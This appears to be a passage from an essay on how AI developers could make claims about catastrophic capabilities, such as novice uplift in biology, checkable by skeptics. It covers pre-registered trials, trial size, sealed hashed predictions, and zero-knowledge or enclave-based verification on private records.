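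Most catastrophe threat models depend on how people and institutions behave. The company that says its model could help start a pandemic can't write a program to determine whether a novice would keep going after a month of failed experiments, whether a supplier would become suspicious of an order, or how quickly health officials would contain an outbreak. It could assign a probability to each step and prove that it had multiplied them correctly, but a skeptic would dispute the probabilities.

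A claimant can still break the threat model into steps and prove the one or two that a program can check. Skeptics can then concentrate on the rest. In Google's warning, the proof covers the circuit, but people have to judge for themselves when somebody will build a machine that can run it and whether cryptocurrencies will have changed their cryptography by then.

### Trials of whether AI helps novices

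An experiment that gives AI to a random half of a group of novices can test some steps that a program can't. If the researchers publicly register the plan beforehand, skeptics can object to the design before anyone knows the outcome, and can tell if anyone later changes the definition of success. Outsiders can also notice if the results are never published, whereas a company could quietly drop an unregistered experiment.

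*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a trial of this kind. Novices attempted five laboratory tasks in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Half could use AI models, and the other half had only the internet. The researchers registered the trial before it started. They registered the statistical analysis later, but before they learned which participants were in which group, so they could not have tailored the analysis to the result.

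An advisory board of security and virology experts had to authorise publication, and two of the funders, including an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, had a representative on it. The funders had no authority over the design, but a skeptic could reasonably ask what would have happened if the board had found the results too alarming to publish. Registration doesn't prevent a board from withholding results, though it would make their absence easy to notice.

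Trials on a computer are easier to run. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, reports that novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts had also been tested on four of the sets of tasks, and the novices with AI beat them on three. This is strong evidence against the view that chatbots just repeat what a search engine would find. It is weaker evidence about attacks, because someone who answers questions well on a screen may still contaminate their samples in the lab. The AI models often did better alone than the novices did using them, so the trial may also understate what a more skilled user could get out of them.

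A laboratory trial needs to be large for a negative result to be reassuring. Suppose that 10% of novices succeed without AI and 20% succeed with it. A trial with 50 people in each group would miss that doubling about 70% of the time, and lowering the chance of missing it to 20% would take about 200 people in each group. Skeptics who write down in advance what would change their minds should therefore also specify how large a trial must be for a negative result to count.

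### Sealed predictions

A claimant that can't reveal a threat model can still stake its reputation on a prediction that follows from it. It could write the prediction down, publish a hash of it, and name a date for revealing it. Anthropic's April hashes worked roughly like this, and each had a deadline for revealing what had been hashed.

Software flaws suit this arrangement because a patch makes them mostly safe to reveal. A method for starting a pandemic may stay dangerous for decades, so the company in the earlier example could never open a commitment to the method. It should instead seal a prediction about a result, such as that novices with AI will finish a certain task at least twice as often as novices without it in an independent trial before the end of 2027. Sealing the prediction avoids pointing attackers to the task or influencing the people who run the trial.

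Suppose the prediction has an 80% chance of coming true if the danger is real and a 10% chance if it is not. A success would then raise the skeptic's estimate from 9.5% to about 46%.

The company could cheat by sealing many predictions and opening only the successful ones. With ten independent predictions that each have a 10% chance of coming true, it has a 65% chance of getting at least one right. It should number its predictions, say how many there are, and open them all on the same day. Skeptics should count any that stay sealed as failures. Skeptics could also seal their own forecasts for the same trial, so that neither side can claim afterwards to have expected the result.

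### Running a skeptic's test on private data

Google's checking program was public, and only its input was secret. In the same way, a skeptic could write a program for a company to run on its private records, and the company would release only the answer. A zero-knowledge proof can show that the company ran the program correctly. Alternatively, a secure enclave, which is a sealed-off part of a computer chip, can run the agreed program and sign the result. This takes less computation, but the skeptic has to trust the chip's manufacturer.

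Suppose the company reports that 20 of 40 novices succeeded with its chatbot and 10 of 40 with a search engine, after it excluded ten people from each group. A skeptic who suspects that the exclusions skewed the result could write a program that counts everyone. If all ten people excluded from the search-engine group had succeeded and all ten excluded from the chatbot group had failed, the true result would be 20 of 50 in both groups, and the effect would disappear. The program would output two numbers and reveal nothing about the task.

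The company should publish a hash of its records before it sees the skeptic's program, and the program should check that the records match the hash. Otherwise the company could edit the records to get the result it wants.

The company would also need to approve each program and limit how many it runs. Twenty well-chosen yes-or-no questions can pick out one possibility from a million, so a saboteur posing as a skeptic could reconstruct a secret from harmless-looking answers. The forged proof is another reason for caution, as Trail of Bits suspects that Google left out some safety checks to save computing time. Before anyone relies on such a system, the company should publish it with dummy data and pay people to try to break it.

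Even a flawless proof system can't show that the records are true. A company could invent 100 participants, publish a hash of their records and pass every test a skeptic devised. An independent observer would have to watch the trial and publish a hash of each day's results before the company could change them.
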